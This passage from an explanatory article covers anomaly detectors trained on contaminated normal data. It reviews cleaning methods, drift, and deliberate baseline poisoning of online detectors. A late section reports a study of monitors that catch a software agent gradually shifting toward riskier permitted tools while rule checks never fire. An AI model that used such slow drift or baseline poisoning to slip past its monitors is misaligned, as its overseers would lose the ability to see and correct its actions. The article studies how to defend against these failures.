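The percentages are also ambiguous. The paper describes them as contamination of the training set, but by its own figures only about 11,000 sessions in the training period, or 3.2%, were abnormal. Reaching 5% would have required leaving out many ordinary sessions, which the paper does not mention. The description of the method refers instead to relabelling "a certain fraction of abnormal sequences". If 5% means that one in twenty abnormal sessions was relabelled, less than 0.2% of the training set was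 contaminated, and the monitor is far more sensitive to contamination than the table suggests.

### Contamination in medical and industrial recordings

In *IMPACT*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) contaminated eight collections of time series at a rate of 2%. The collections include heart recordings, brain recordings of patients with epilepsy, and spoken digits. Unlike most monitors in this field, theirs also learns from ten labelled events of each kind.

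Their method searches for contamination by estimating the influence of each training example:

1. Train a first model on all the data, treating unlabelled examples as normal.
2. For each example, estimate how the model's error on a separate validation set would change if the example counted for slightly less.
3. If the error would fall, treat the example as a hidden event.
4. Change its label from normal to event, and train the final model.

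The team also tried two other versions, one that left the suspected events out and one that kept them in as normal data. The difference in performance between the two roughly measures the harm these events do. Performance is the chance that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary example, which is 50% for guessing. Keeping the suspected events in lowered this figure on all eight collections, from a loss of 0.6 points on the spoken digits to 11.3 points on the brain recordings. The loss was less than 2 points on five of the eight.

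These losses may be larger than those 2% contamination usually causes. The method selects examples because they appear to harm the model, whether or not they are real events, so removing them is likely to help.

Relabelling the suspects as events gained less than 2 points over leaving them out. When the team relabelled random examples as events instead, the results on seven of the eight collections were worse than when it kept the suspects as normal data. Teaching a model that normal behaviour is an event can evidently do more harm than leaving some events in the normal data.

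### Why the best method on clean data can be the worst choice

*TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (Marszałek, Kuśmierczyk and Śmieja, 2026) compared 17 methods on 38 real datasets, including medical tests, card payments and network connections. Each method was tested first with a reference set containing no events, then with one containing events at the dataset's overall rate, which ranged from 0.03% to 36% across the datasets. The table shows selected averages on the same measure, on which guessing scores 50%.

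| Method | How it scores a case | Clean reference set | Contaminated reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, adapted | Density estimated by a large pretrained network | 88.9% | 67.6% |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the data are around it, compared with around its neighbours | 83.9% | 62.9% |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate it from the rest | 82.3% | 77.7% |
| ECOD | How far it lies towards the extremes of each measurement | 75.3% | 75.2% |

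The adapted TabPFN beat ECOD by more than 13 points with clean data but trailed it by nearly 8 points with contaminated data. A designer who chose a method from a benchmark with clean training data could therefore pick one of the methods that contamination harms most.

This pattern fits the second calculation. A flexible density estimate can assign high probability to a small group of past events, and therefore to new events like them. ECOD scores each measurement separately, using only how extreme its value is. Extra events at the far end of the range make a new one score as somewhat less extreme, but it usually still ranks above the ordinary cases.

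The averages probably exaggerate the harm to methods that rely on close matches. Twelve of the datasets had fewer than 1,000 cases, and the benchmark enlarged them by resampling. Copies of one event could then end up in both the reference set and the test set, where the reference copy would very easily mask the test copy.

Marszałek and colleagues introduce TACTIC, a network trained on artificial datasets to judge new cases against a reference set. They trained one version with clean reference sets and another with reference sets containing added events, equal to between 5% and 30% of the number of ordinary cases. The first averaged 90.4% on clean data and the second 80.6% on contaminated data, each the best result in its setting. As contamination rose to 20%, the first version lost its lead over the older methods. The second held up better, but it still scored well below what the first achieved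 with a clean reference set.

### When a few events do little harm

Contamination made almost no difference in some of these datasets. The next table compares isolation forests with a nearest-neighbour method, which scores a case by its distance from similar cases in the reference set. All five datasets had enough cases to avoid the copying problem.

| Dataset | Share of events | Nearest neighbours, clean | Nearest neighbours, contaminated | Isolation forest, clean | Isolation forest, contaminated |
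|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email connections | 0.03% | 95.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Web connections | 0.39% | 100.0% | 5.2% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.3% | 99.9% | 72.2% | 97.5% | 95.2% |
| Thyroid tests | 2.5% | 98.1% | 95.9% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Spoken vowels | 3.4% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 77.6% | 73.4% |

The most striking result is for web connections, where fewer than four events per thousand cases took the nearest-neighbour method from almost perfect to far worse than guessing. An event then scored lower than an ordinary connection about 95% of the time.

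The number of past events explains part of this. The benchmark cut large datasets to 10,000 cases and used 70% of them as the reference set, which left about 27 events for the web connections and about two for the email connections. A common version of the method measures the distance from a new case to its fifth-nearest reference case. The five cases nearest to a new web event can all be earlier events, so the distance can be small, but a new email event has only about two earlier events near it, so its fifth-nearest case is ordinary and the distance stays large.

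Undetected events must also resemble later ones to hide them. Their number can't be the whole explanation, because the vowels had a contamination rate nearly nine times as high as the web connections and lost only one point. The web events are probably almost identical, so each new one is closer to earlier ones than ordinary connections are to one another. If the unusual vowels differ from each other about as much as they differ from the ordinary ones, an earlier unusual vowel doesn't help match a new one.

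How much undetected events hide later ones also depends on the method. An isolation forest usually builds each tree from a random sample of about 256 cases. At an event rate of 0.39%, such a sample contains about one event, which is still easy to separate from the rest. The isolation forest could therefore still detect the web events, even though the nearest-neighbour method no longer could.

Marszałek and colleagues tested the effect of similarity more directly with artificial data, in which events made up 5% to 25% of both the reference set and the test set. Most methods still ranked the events almost perfectly above the ordinary cases when the events were scattered widely, but many did much worse when the events formed tight groups far from the ordinary data. The adapted TabPFN scored only 71% on these groups. Groups that far away should be easy to find with a clean reference set, so the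 events in the reference set probably caused the poor results.

Undetected events that make up 1% of the normal data can therefore be harmless in one system and disable detection in another. A factory whose past breakdowns all had different causes may lose little by leaving them in its normal data. But if the same pump has failed in the same way thirty times, a flexible monitor trained on those records can learn to treat the next such failure as normal.

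## Cleaning the normal data and limiting the damage

Nobody has marked the pump's thirty failures in its records, so the operator can't simply remove them before fitting a monitor. The operator can instead use statistics that a few events hardly affect, look for likely events and remove them, or correct the monitor's scores after training. All three methods work best when events are rare and unlike one another.

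### Medians and other robust estimates

Extreme readings change the average and standard deviation much more than they change the median, which is the middle reading. To measure spread using medians, the forester takes each reading's distance from the median, finds the median of those distances and multiplies it by 1.48. For readings that follow a normal curve, the result equals the standard deviation.

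The five July readings with one unnoticed felling were 0.78, 0.78, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.66. Their median is 0.78, the distances from it are 0, 0, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.12, and the robust spread is 1.48 times the median distance of 0.04, or 0.059. A new felling at 0.66 then scores −2.0. This is hardly better than the −1.9 from the average and standard deviation, and an alarm set at −3 still misses the new felling. With only five readings, one unnoticed felling is enough to shift the median.

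The method works much better with hundreds of readings. The next table assumes that ordinary readings follow a normal curve and that every felling lowers greenness by seven standard deviations.

| Share of fellings in the data | Score of a new felling, from average and standard deviation | Score from median and robust spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.6 | −6.5 |
| 10% | −2.7 | −6.0 |
| 20% | −1.9 | −4.8 |
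| 40% | −1.2 | −2.1 |

For several measurements at once, statisticians use the minimum covariance determinant, which computes the average and covariance from only the most tightly packed part of the data, often about half. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, consider such estimates poorly suited to complex data with many measurements, such as raw network traffic. Robust estimates also protect only the centre and the spread, so a neural network can still learn to predict the event, and event scores can still raise the threshold.

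### Why contamination usually lowers the false-alarm rate

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied the threshold. They assume that the monitor uses conformal p-values. Let the reference set contain n₀ ordinary cases and n₁ events, let α be the chosen false-alarm rate, and let F be the average share of the reference events that score at or below the threshold. They prove that

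false-alarm rate ≤ α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] · (1 − α − F)

The proof works by counting the scores above the threshold. Only a share α of all the scores can be there, so each event score above the threshold leaves room for one fewer ordinary score. Because a new ordinary case is equally likely to take any rank among the ordinary ones, this lowers its chance of scoring above the threshold.

Suppose there are 1,000 reference scores, 50 of them from events, and α is 1%. About ten scores are above the threshold. If five of those are from events, F is 45/50, or 0.9, and the false-alarm rate is at most 0.53%. If all ten are from events, the false-alarm rate is almost zero.

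The false-alarm rate stays below α as long as F is less than 1 − α, which here means that more than 1% of the reference events score above the threshold. This condition fails when the detector gives events lower scores than ordinary cases, as the nearest-neighbour method did with the near-identical web connections. The false-alarm rate can then exceed its target, but even if no reference event scores above the threshold, the limit in this example rises only from 1% to 1.05%.

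The result assumes that new ordinary cases resemble the ordinary cases in the reference set. In the server-log experiment, false alarms rose with contamination, but the test sessions came from a later period, so the rise doesn't contradict the result.

### Deleting suspects or checking them

Reducing false alarms also reduces detections. Bashari and colleagues measured the loss of detections on six sets of images. The ordinary cases were photographs of animals and vehicles, and the events were images of other kinds, such as handwritten digits or house numbers. They contaminated the training data and the reference data at the same rate and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table shows the results with 5% contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

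| Treatment of the reference set | Detection rate, relative to no treatment | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| Remove every event, using the true labels | 1.96 | 0.9% |
| Delete the highest 5% of scores unchecked | 4.16 | 3.6% |
| Have people label the 50 highest scores and remove the events | 1.79 | 0.8% |
| Have people label 50 random cases and keep only the ordinary ones | 0 | 0% |

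The detection rates were low. When the events were handwritten digits, the monitor detected 13% of them using the contaminated reference set and 33% using a clean one.

Deleting the highest scores leads to more detections but also more false alarms. The researchers deleted exactly the true share of events, but the detector was imperfect, so many of the deleted cases were ordinary. In a set of 1,000 cases with 50 events, deleting the 50 highest scores and applying a 1% threshold to the rest puts the threshold near the 60th-highest original score. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, about 34 of those 60 cases were ordinary. Every row of the table uses the same detector, so the extra detections come only from the lower threshold. A team could get the same detections without deleting anything, by openly accepting a false-alarm rate of 3.6%.

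Labelling avoids this because the ordinary cases go back into the reference set. Fifty labels recovered about four-fifths of the lost detections at 5% contamination and all of them at 1% contamination. Using the same number of labels to build a reference set from a random sample was useless, because no p-value can be as low as 1% with at most 50 reference scores.

The researchers also prove that checking the highest scores keeps the false-alarm rate near or below its target if the number of labels is at most α(n + 1), where α is the target rate and n is the size of the reference set. With 50 labels and a 1% target, the reference set needs at least 4,999 scores. In tests on card payments and network connections, the rate stayed close to the target even when the reference set was too small to meet this condition.

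### Which events survive

The detector that picks the suspects learned from the same contaminated data. If it learned to treat a fault as normal, it gives that fault a low score and nobody checks it. Bashari and colleagues point out that more contamination in the training data weakens the detector, which then selects worse suspects for labelling.

Three kinds of event are therefore likely to stay in the data: faults that recur in much the same form, faults that closely resemble ordinary operation, and deterioration too slow to produce a high score. Recurring faults are also the most likely to hide later events. Someone who checks the pump's highest scores might find a burst pipe and a broken sensor but leave all thirty failures in the data.

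Cleaning can also remove normal states. A factory's annual shutdown may look more unusual than any of its faults, and if it is deleted from the data, the monitor will raise a false alarm every year. Retraining the detector on the cleaned data and searching again can help if the first round removed some copies of a fault, but if it removed none, that fault now makes up a slightly larger share of the remaining data.

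### Giving suspects less influence in training

A program can keep suspect readings but give them less weight. In the earlier example, the 1% of readings with residuals ten times the usual size accounted for half of the total squared error. If each of them counts for only a tenth as much, their share falls to about 9%, and learning to predict them reduces the total error much less. Masakuna and colleagues describe IAD, a method of this kind that sets the weights from the reconstruction errors during training and doesn't require the contamination rate as an input.

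Mou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, go further and train the network to push suspects away. Their network turns each stretch of a time series into a list of numbers and learns to place normal stretches near a common centre:

1. For the first few passes through the data, treat every stretch as normal.
2. After that, rank the stretches in each batch by their distance from the centre, and mark the farthest as suspects. The designer chooses what share to mark.
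3. Adjust the network to move the suspects away from the centre and everything else towards it.
4. Rank the stretches again on the next pass, so that a stretch can stop being a suspect.

The correction raised the average F1 from 43.7% to 50.1% on measurements from internet companies' cloud services, where 3.2% of the training stretches contained anomalies. Individual runs varied by several points, so the average of ten runs is only moderately strong evidence of a gain. On a collection with clean training data, F1 fell from 56.3% to 55.6%. A milder version, which lets a share of the stretches lie outside the normal region without pushing them away, did worse than no correction on both collections.

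The correction may help more when contamination is heavier. When Mou and colleagues added between half and seven times the original number of anomalies to the cloud-service data, F1 averaged 0.54 with the correction and 0.41 without it, although they did not repeat these runs. The results are sensitive to the share of the data treated as suspect. If the designer sets this share too high, the network learns to treat ordinary data as events. In most of the IMPACT experiments, this mistake did more harm than the contamination itself.

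### Models that have had less chance to learn the events

Two recent methods try to avoid the circularity by flagging suspect examples with models trained on only part of the data or for only a short time.

*Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) splits the training images at random into five subsets and trains a model on each. All five models then give every image an anomaly score. A scratch that occurs once can influence only one model, so the other four should still give it a high score. The method averages the five scores, keeps the 40% of images with the lowest averages and trains the final detector on those.

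This method fails when a defect is common. If the same defect occurs 20 times, there is about a 94% chance that all five subsets contain it, with an average of four examples in each, and the models then all classify it as normal. Zhang and colleagues observe that once contamination reaches 20%, the models increasingly learn the anomalies in their own subsets. Using more subsets would leave fewer examples of a defect in each, but seven worked less well than five because each model was trained on too few normal images.

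The tests used Real-IAD, a set of about 150,000 photographs of industrial objects. The chance that a defective image scored higher than a good one was 93.4% with clean training data, 91.5% with 10% contamination and 87.0% with 40%. SoftPatch, an older method that discards suspicious parts of images, fell only from 91.4% to 89.3% over the same range and did better than Zhang and colleagues' detector from 20% contamination upward. Zhang and colleagues did not report how their detector performs without the cleaning, so the size of the gain is unknown. The cleaning also discards more than half of the good images when contamination is 10%. That may do little harm with mass-produced parts that look alike, but it could remove every dry summer from a forester's records.

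Masakuna and colleagues developed the other method. It follows an autoencoder through only its first ten rounds of training, while its reconstructions are still unstable:

1. After each round, measure how similar every observation is to its reconstruction.
2. Calculate how much this similarity changed from the round before.
3. Take the standard deviation of those changes, which gives one number for each observation.
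4. Use an isolation forest to find unusual numbers, and delete those observations.
5. Train any monitor on what remains.

For example, if the similarity rises steadily through 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, every change is 0.1 and the standard deviation of the changes is zero. If it jumps through 0.5, 0.8, 0.55 and 0.85, the standard deviation is 0.26. The method assumes that events follow less common paths than ordinary observations.

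Across ten datasets, the cleaning raised F1 by an average of 11.2% and kept at least 90% of the ordinary data. The benefit depended heavily on the monitor. Average F1 rose from 0.23 to 0.50 for the local outlier factor, which compares each case with its neighbours, but only from 0.72 to 0.74 for an autoencoder. This fits the earlier finding that past events do the most harm to methods that look for close matches. In most cases, the cleaning also improved two neural networks more than IAD's weighting did, and using both methods usually worked better than weighting alone.

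The method works poorly when contamination exceeds about 23%, probably because the paths that events follow are then no longer rare. It also deletes some observations from data that contain no events.

### Correcting scores with outside evidence

A company that buys a finished monitor may be unable to retrain it or inspect its training data. Patra and Ben Taieb designed a method called EPHAD for this situation. It adds a second opinion to the monitor's score:

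revised score = s(x) + T(x)/β

Here s(x) is the monitor's score for how normal an observation x is, T(x) is the outside evidence that x is normal, and a smaller β gives that evidence more influence.

Suppose a contaminated model gives 10% of its probability to a recurring fault. Let T be 1 for ordinary cases and 0 for the fault, and let β be 0.5. If s is the logarithm of the model's probability, the correction multiplies the probability of ordinary cases by e², or about 7.4. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the fault's share falls from 10% to 1.5%. If the evidence were wrong and T were 0 for ordinary cases and 1 for the fault, the fault's share would rise to 45%.

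Patra and Ben Taieb prove that the correction brings the model closer to the true distribution of ordinary cases exactly when the average of T/β over those cases is greater than log Z. Z is the average of exp(T/β) under the contaminated model. In the example, T/β is 2 for every ordinary case and log Z is 1.91, so the correction helps.

For images, the evidence came from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. The program checks whether a picture is closer to a description such as "flawless cable" or to one such as "damaged cable". The table shows some results at 10% contamination, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. MVTec is a collection of photographs of industrial objects and surfaces. The last column uses a version that sets β automatically from the test data.

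| Detector and images | Detector alone | CLIP alone | Combined, β = 0.5 | Combined, automatic β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore on MVTec | 70.5% | 86.3% | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| CFLOW on MVTec | 87.6% | 86.3% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| PatchCore on Real-IAD | 70.1% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 77.2% |
| Reverse distillation on Real-IAD | 89.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% | 72.8% |

PatchCore gained 16 points on MVTec mostly because CLIP was much better than the contaminated detector, since CLIP alone did almost as well as the combination. The test also made contamination unusually harmful, because the defective images added to the training data stayed in the test set. In the last row, the evidence was much weaker than the detector and made its results much worse. The combinations that beat both of their parts, such as CFLOW with CLIP, support the method better.

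For tables of numbers, Patra and Ben Taieb took the evidence from other anomaly detectors run on the test data. These detectors can miss the same anomalies as the monitor, and their evidence can also be inaccurate. On one set of handwritten digits, evidence from the local outlier factor reduced an isolation forest's score from 81.9% to 55.6%.

### Frequent fault or ordinary state

Suppose a pump vibrates strongly on 8% of days. The plant may run it faster on those days, or a bearing may keep slipping. If both causes would produce the same readings, a program that uses only the readings must give the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. More readings would make the 8% estimate more precise, but they would not identify the cause.

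Purely statistical cleaning gets around this by assuming that events are rare, varied or hard to learn. The readings can't show whether the assumption holds for this pump. Someone has to find out from another source:

- An engineer can inspect the pump and label some of the days. But people who have lived with a fault for long enough may call it normal, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the leaking valve.
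- Incident and repair records may show what happened on the days in question, although they leave out faults that nobody noticed.
- An independent sensor can measure the suspected cause directly. A speed gauge would show whether the pump was running faster, just as a valve-position sensor could have shown that the relief valve was open.
- Readings from a known clean period, such as the weeks after an overhaul, show whether the pattern occurs when the pump is sound. The comparison is fair only if the workload was similar.

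### A procedure for cleaning

An operator could combine these methods in the following order:

1. Use incident records, independent sensors and known clean periods to remove the events that somebody can already identify.
2. Draw a random sample from the remaining data and have people label it without seeing the monitor's scores. The share of events in the sample estimates the contamination rate.
3. Compare that estimate with the chosen false-alarm rate. If even its upper limit is well below the false-alarm rate, the remaining events should have little effect on the threshold, although a flexible model may still learn them.
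4. Otherwise, fit a first monitor with robust estimates, have people check its highest scores, and remove only the confirmed events.
5. Sort the remaining data into groups of similar observations and have someone who knows the system examine a few from each, however normal their scores. This is the step most likely to find the thirty pump failures.
6. Refit the monitor, take reference scores from separate data cleaned in the same way, and label a new random sample to see how much contamination is left.
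7. Plant known events in the test data. Then add copies of them to the training data as well, refit, and measure how far the detection rate falls.

If 3 of 300 randomly chosen cases are events, the estimated contamination rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If none are, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. These figures depend on accurate labels, so if the reviewers overlook half of the events, the true rate is about twice the estimate. The cases must also be independent, so 300 readings from one afternoon would be a poor basis for estimating the rate over the rest of the year.

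Labels from the highest scores can't replace the random sample. If people find 20 events among the 50 highest scores in a set of 10,000, they know only that the contamination rate was at least 0.2%. Patra and Ben Taieb mention two ways to estimate the rate without labelling the data. One is to use the known rate from a similar dataset, and the other is to fit a statistical model to the anomaly scores. Estimating the rate from the scores is circular in the same way as cleaning, because a fault that the detector has learned doesn't get a high score.

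Sometimes the contamination rate can't be usefully estimated. The security team with a false-alarm rate of 0.002% would have to label about 150,000 random connections, and find no break-ins, to show that contamination was below that rate. In other systems, nobody can recognise an event from old records. The operator should then plan for a range of contamination rates, for instance by repeating the last step of the procedure with copies making up 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the training data. A method that does slightly worse on clean data but keeps working across the range is safer.

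The operator can also add alarms that don't depend on past data, such as a limit from the equipment's design. The 130°F rule at Three Mile Island was such a limit.

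## Keeping the baseline current without learning the event

Even clean data from normal operation goes out of date. Machines wear, customers change their habits and engineers replace parts, so a monitor fitted to last year's data gradually raises more false alarms. The operator can prevent this by refitting the monitor to recent data, but then a slow event can become part of the baseline before anyone notices it.

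### A slow rise against two baselines

Suppose a pump's vibration has long been steady, with a standard deviation of 1, and then starts to rise by 0.02 a day. One monitor compares each day's reading with a frozen mean from before the rise, and another compares it with a rolling mean of the previous 50 readings. Both raise an alarm when the difference reaches 3. The table ignores noise.

| Day of the rise | Reading | Gap from the frozen mean | Rolling mean | Gap from the rolling mean |
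|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.49 | 0.51 |
| 150 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.49 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.49 | 0.51 |

The gap from the frozen mean reaches 3 on day 150, but the gap from the rolling mean stays at 0.51 however high the vibration climbs. The previous 50 readings are on average 25.5 days old, and the vibration rises by 0.02 a day, so the gap is always 25.5 × 0.02. The vibration would have to rise about six times as fast for this monitor to raise an alarm. A CUSUM monitor designed for small shifts could detect a steady gap of 0.51, but if the vibration rose by only 0.002 a day, the gap would be about 0.05.

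The frozen mean is the better baseline if a bearing is wearing out, but it causes more and more false alarms if the plant is just pumping a little more water each day. With ordinary noise added, about 2% of readings exceed the threshold around day 50, 16% around day 100 and half around day 150.

### Updating the baseline at a water plant

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured both problems on recordings from three industrial test sites. They took the residuals of five existing detectors and changed only the reference, meaning the average and covariance used to turn residuals into scores. They compared three versions:

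- The frozen reference came from the training data and never changed.
- The rolling reference was refitted every hour to 12 hours of data, ending an hour before the readings it scored.
- The guarded reference worked like the rolling one, but skipped a refit if more than 20% of the previous hour's readings had unusually high scores. It could skip at most 24 refits in a row.

At SWaT, the water treatment plant, the frozen reference was badly out of date. For four of the five detectors, a threshold that only 1% of training readings exceeded later flagged 78% to 80% of normal readings. But the recording contains a ten-hour attack, which would fill most of a 12-hour window. The table shows the chance that a reading from an attack scored higher than a normal one.

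| Detector | Frozen | Rolling | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 81.4% | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| FuSAGNet | 84.8% | 70.9% | 92.0% |
| TranAD | 42.8% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| NSIBF | 83.6% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| GeCo | 88.7% | 51.8% | 51.8% |

GeCo's frozen reference still worked well, flagging only 1.3% of normal readings, but updating it brought the detector's performance close to random guessing. The guard made no difference for GeCo or TranAD, which suggests that it rarely or never stopped a refit. A guard that relies on high scores can't prevent a refit on an event that produces too few of them.

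Shi and colleagues also tried updating only where the reference looked out of date. They compared each detector's typical score with the value expected under a correct reference, and updated the reference if the score was more than ten times that value. Averaged over the five detectors and three sites, the chance of ranking an attack reading above a normal one was 75.1% with no updates, 75.9% with guarded updates everywhere and 80.9% with selective updates. The rule requires the whole recording, so an operator could not have applied it in real time. A long attack can also raise the typical score. On recordings of short batch processes, only 5 of the 17 references updated under this rule improved.

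Sometimes only the threshold needs updating. For NSIBF, a threshold based on recent scores cut false alarms from 80% to 3.3% of normal readings and still flagged 71% of attack readings. When the reference was updated as well, only 40% of attack readings were flagged. FuSAGNet, by contrast, flagged 71% of attack readings with a guarded reference but only 20% with a new threshold alone.

### Slow drift in simulated robots

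A frozen baseline can also miss slow changes. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted four simulated robots' observations of their own movement. The robots were HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. A neural network predicted each robot's next observation, and the squared prediction error was the warning signal.

Each trial lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an offset to the velocity readings. In the linear version, the offset after t steps was ε·t, so it kept growing. In the periodic version, it was ε·sin(2πt/100), which swings between ε and −ε every 100 steps. Hong tried 16 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.5, with 80 trials for each combination of settings.

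Three kinds of detector compared the errors with those from before the drift. The first flagged a smoothed error that stayed several standard deviations too high, the second flagged errors that varied more than usual, and the third flagged errors above the 95th or 99th percentile of the pre-drift errors.

With linear drift, the detection rate rose steeply from near zero to near 100% as ε increased. The value of ε at which this happened depended on the robot and the detector's settings, ranging from 0.0001–0.001 for Ant to 0.007–0.012 for Hopper. Hong also trained networks of three sizes. The larger ones predicted better but did not detect slower drift. Hong attributes this to the detector dividing the prediction error by its usual spread, since a better network lowers both.

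This threshold probably depends partly on the length of the trials. Linear drift keeps growing, so a drift too slow to detect in 700 steps might be obvious after 7,000. Similarly, a 100-day trial of the pump with a frozen mean would catch a rise of 0.03 a day but miss one of 0.02, even though the slower rise would reach the alarm level 50 days later.

Hopper often fell over before any detector raised an alarm. With ε at 0.05, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector had reacted by then. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data to react. Hopper was unstable even with almost no drift, falling in about half of those trials, but Walker2d showed the same problem to a lesser extent. When a system fails this quickly, a better baseline helps little unless the detector also reacts sooner.

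### Why the periodic drift went unnoticed

No detector found the periodic drift, even with ε at 0.5. Hong argues that the positive and negative halves of each cycle cancel, so the prediction error contains no information about the drift and no detector could find it.

This explanation doesn't fit squared errors, which can't cancel because they are never negative. Suppose a residual normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a wave of height A is added to it. The average residual over a full cycle is still 0, but the average squared residual rises from 1 to 1 + A²/2. If A is 1, the average squared residual over 100 independent readings is 1.5, about 3.5 standard deviations above its normal value.

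The size of the offsets is a more likely explanation. By the end of a trial, the linear offset has grown to 700ε, while the periodic one never exceeds ε. Hong reports that, at ε = 0.01, linear drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times its normal level and periodic drift left it unchanged. But at that ε the linear offset reaches 7, while the periodic one is at most 0.01. Even the strongest periodic drift, with ε = 0.5, produces an offset only about as large as a linear drift with ε = 0.0007 reaches by the last step, and many of the detectors missed linear drifts that slow.

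The network's input may also have hidden some of the drift. The wave changes by at most 6% of ε from one step to the next, so the observation the network starts from and the one it must predict have nearly the same offset, and much of that offset could cancel out of the error.

Neither effect fully explains why the detectors missed periodic drift. On HalfCheetah, the most sensitive detectors caught linear drifts that never exceeded about 0.2, well below the peak of the strongest periodic drift. On Walker2d, detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of trials with almost no drift, so they should also have raised some by accident during periodic drift. The paper does not explain why they didn't. A fairer test would use linear and periodic offsets of the same maximum size.

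Other detectors can find periodic changes. *Q-TRACE* (2026) describes a monitor for quantum key distribution, which sends encryption keys as faint pulses of light. In one simulated attack, the generator of random bits favours ones for a while and then zeros, so the bias averages out. The monitor adds up squared residuals and also tests blocks of data shorter than most of the cycles. It detected 57% of these attacks, while none of eight other methods detected more than 7.4%. The periodic result therefore applies to Hong's detectors and offsets, not to periodic drift in general.

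### An agent that drifts within its rules

Software agents can also change gradually without breaking a rule. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, studied agents with permission to use certain tools and to delegate work to other agents. A rule check evaluates each action separately, for example by blocking forbidden tools, so it can't detect that an agent is using permitted but riskier tools more and more often.

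Fernandez's monitor keeps a frozen summary of the agent's first 50 steps and calculates

score = 0.40 · T + 0.35 · C + 0.25 · L

T measures how far the mix of tools has moved from the initial mix, C is the average risk rating of the tools, and L measures the change in how many levels deep the agent delegates. The monitor smooths the score and raises an alarm at 0.20.

In the main test, the agent's use of safe tools fell steadily from 75% to 15% over 200 steps, while its use of intermediate tools, such as those for writing and sending, rose from 20% to 75%. Its use of risky tools rose from 5% to 10%, and it also delegated more deeply. Across six runs, the monitor raised an alarm an average of 126 steps after the drift began (standard deviation 8), while the rule checks never fired. By the time of the alarm, intermediate tools made up about 55% of the agent's choices.

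The agent was simulated in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with a simple program instead of a language model choosing tools according to preset probabilities. Fernandez designed the drift to break no rules, so the rule checks' failure to detect it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The study reports no long run without drift, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A real agent might start using writing tools simply because its user has started a new project.

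A separate simulation included a rolling detector, which compared the agent's recent tool use with its own history. Its score peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the history filled with the new behaviour. The fall shows that the rolling detector lost sensitivity, but not that the frozen comparison was better, because the frozen comparison's score of 0.217 is on a different scale. The frozen comparison took about 200 steps to raise an alarm in 300-step runs and about 740 in 1,000-step runs, where the drift appears to have been spread over the whole run.

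### Limits on deliberate contamination

Someone who knows that a monitor keeps learning might try to move its baseline on purpose. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far such a person could move the baseline of a simple detector that flags any observation more than a distance r from the average of its normal data. The operator watches the false-alarm rate and, if it exceeds a limit α, stops the updates and reloads a safe version.

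Let ν be the share of incoming data that the attacker controls. Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected distance the average can move, in units of r, is at most

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν at 5% and α at 1%, the average moves by at most 0.063r, however long the attempt lasts. If the attacker controls half of the data, the limit rises to 1.02r, which offers little protection.

The proof assumes that the distribution of ordinary data doesn't change. But operators update a baseline because ordinary operation does change, and that change can also raise the false-alarm rate and stop the updates. Someone also has to check enough alarms to know how many are false.

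In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested an autoencoder that was retrained only on data that had raised no alarm. For ten attacks from the SWaT recording, they looked for contamination that would make the detector accept each one without causing false alarms. They succeeded with four, and only after making the attacks much smaller. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked three of the four, and lowering the alarm threshold blocked the other.

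This is encouraging, but the search could have missed such contamination, and the study covered only one type of detector. Kravchik and Shabtai's detector did not learn from data that had raised an alarm, whereas the rolling references that Shi and colleagues tested at the same plant included all data. This may explain why the results differed.

### Comparing the safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the baseline beside the current one. On day 150, the pump's reading is 3 away from the frozen mean but only 0.51 away from the rolling mean. This combination indicates a slow change, and an engineer can then check whether a worn bearing or a heavier workload caused it. A sudden fault would put the reading far from both means.

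*Q-TRACE* compares recent data with both a fixed reference and a moving one, made up of the 48 time windows just before that data. In an early simulation without drift, a version with only the fixed reference detected 74% of attacked links. Ordinary drift cut this to 39% because the thresholds had to allow for the drift. Adding the moving reference raised detection to 59%. These figures come from a single development run.

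A frozen copy is useful only if the operator recorded it under the conditions of normal use. When *Q-TRACE* moved to a real quantum processor, the monitor flagged 92% of the undisturbed cases. This happened because the reference measurements had skipped a waiting period that was part of normal use, not because of slow drift. With a reference recorded under matching conditions, the monitor flagged none of the 66 undisturbed cases, although the researcher planned this second analysis only after the first had failed.

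Delaying updates gives people time to investigate an alarm before the data behind it enter the baseline. The delay must be long enough for the slowest event that matters. For the pump, the rolling window would have to end at least 125 days before each reading for the gap to reach 3. The one-hour delay at SWaT was far too short for a ten-hour attack. But a long delay also makes the monitor slower to adapt to ordinary changes.

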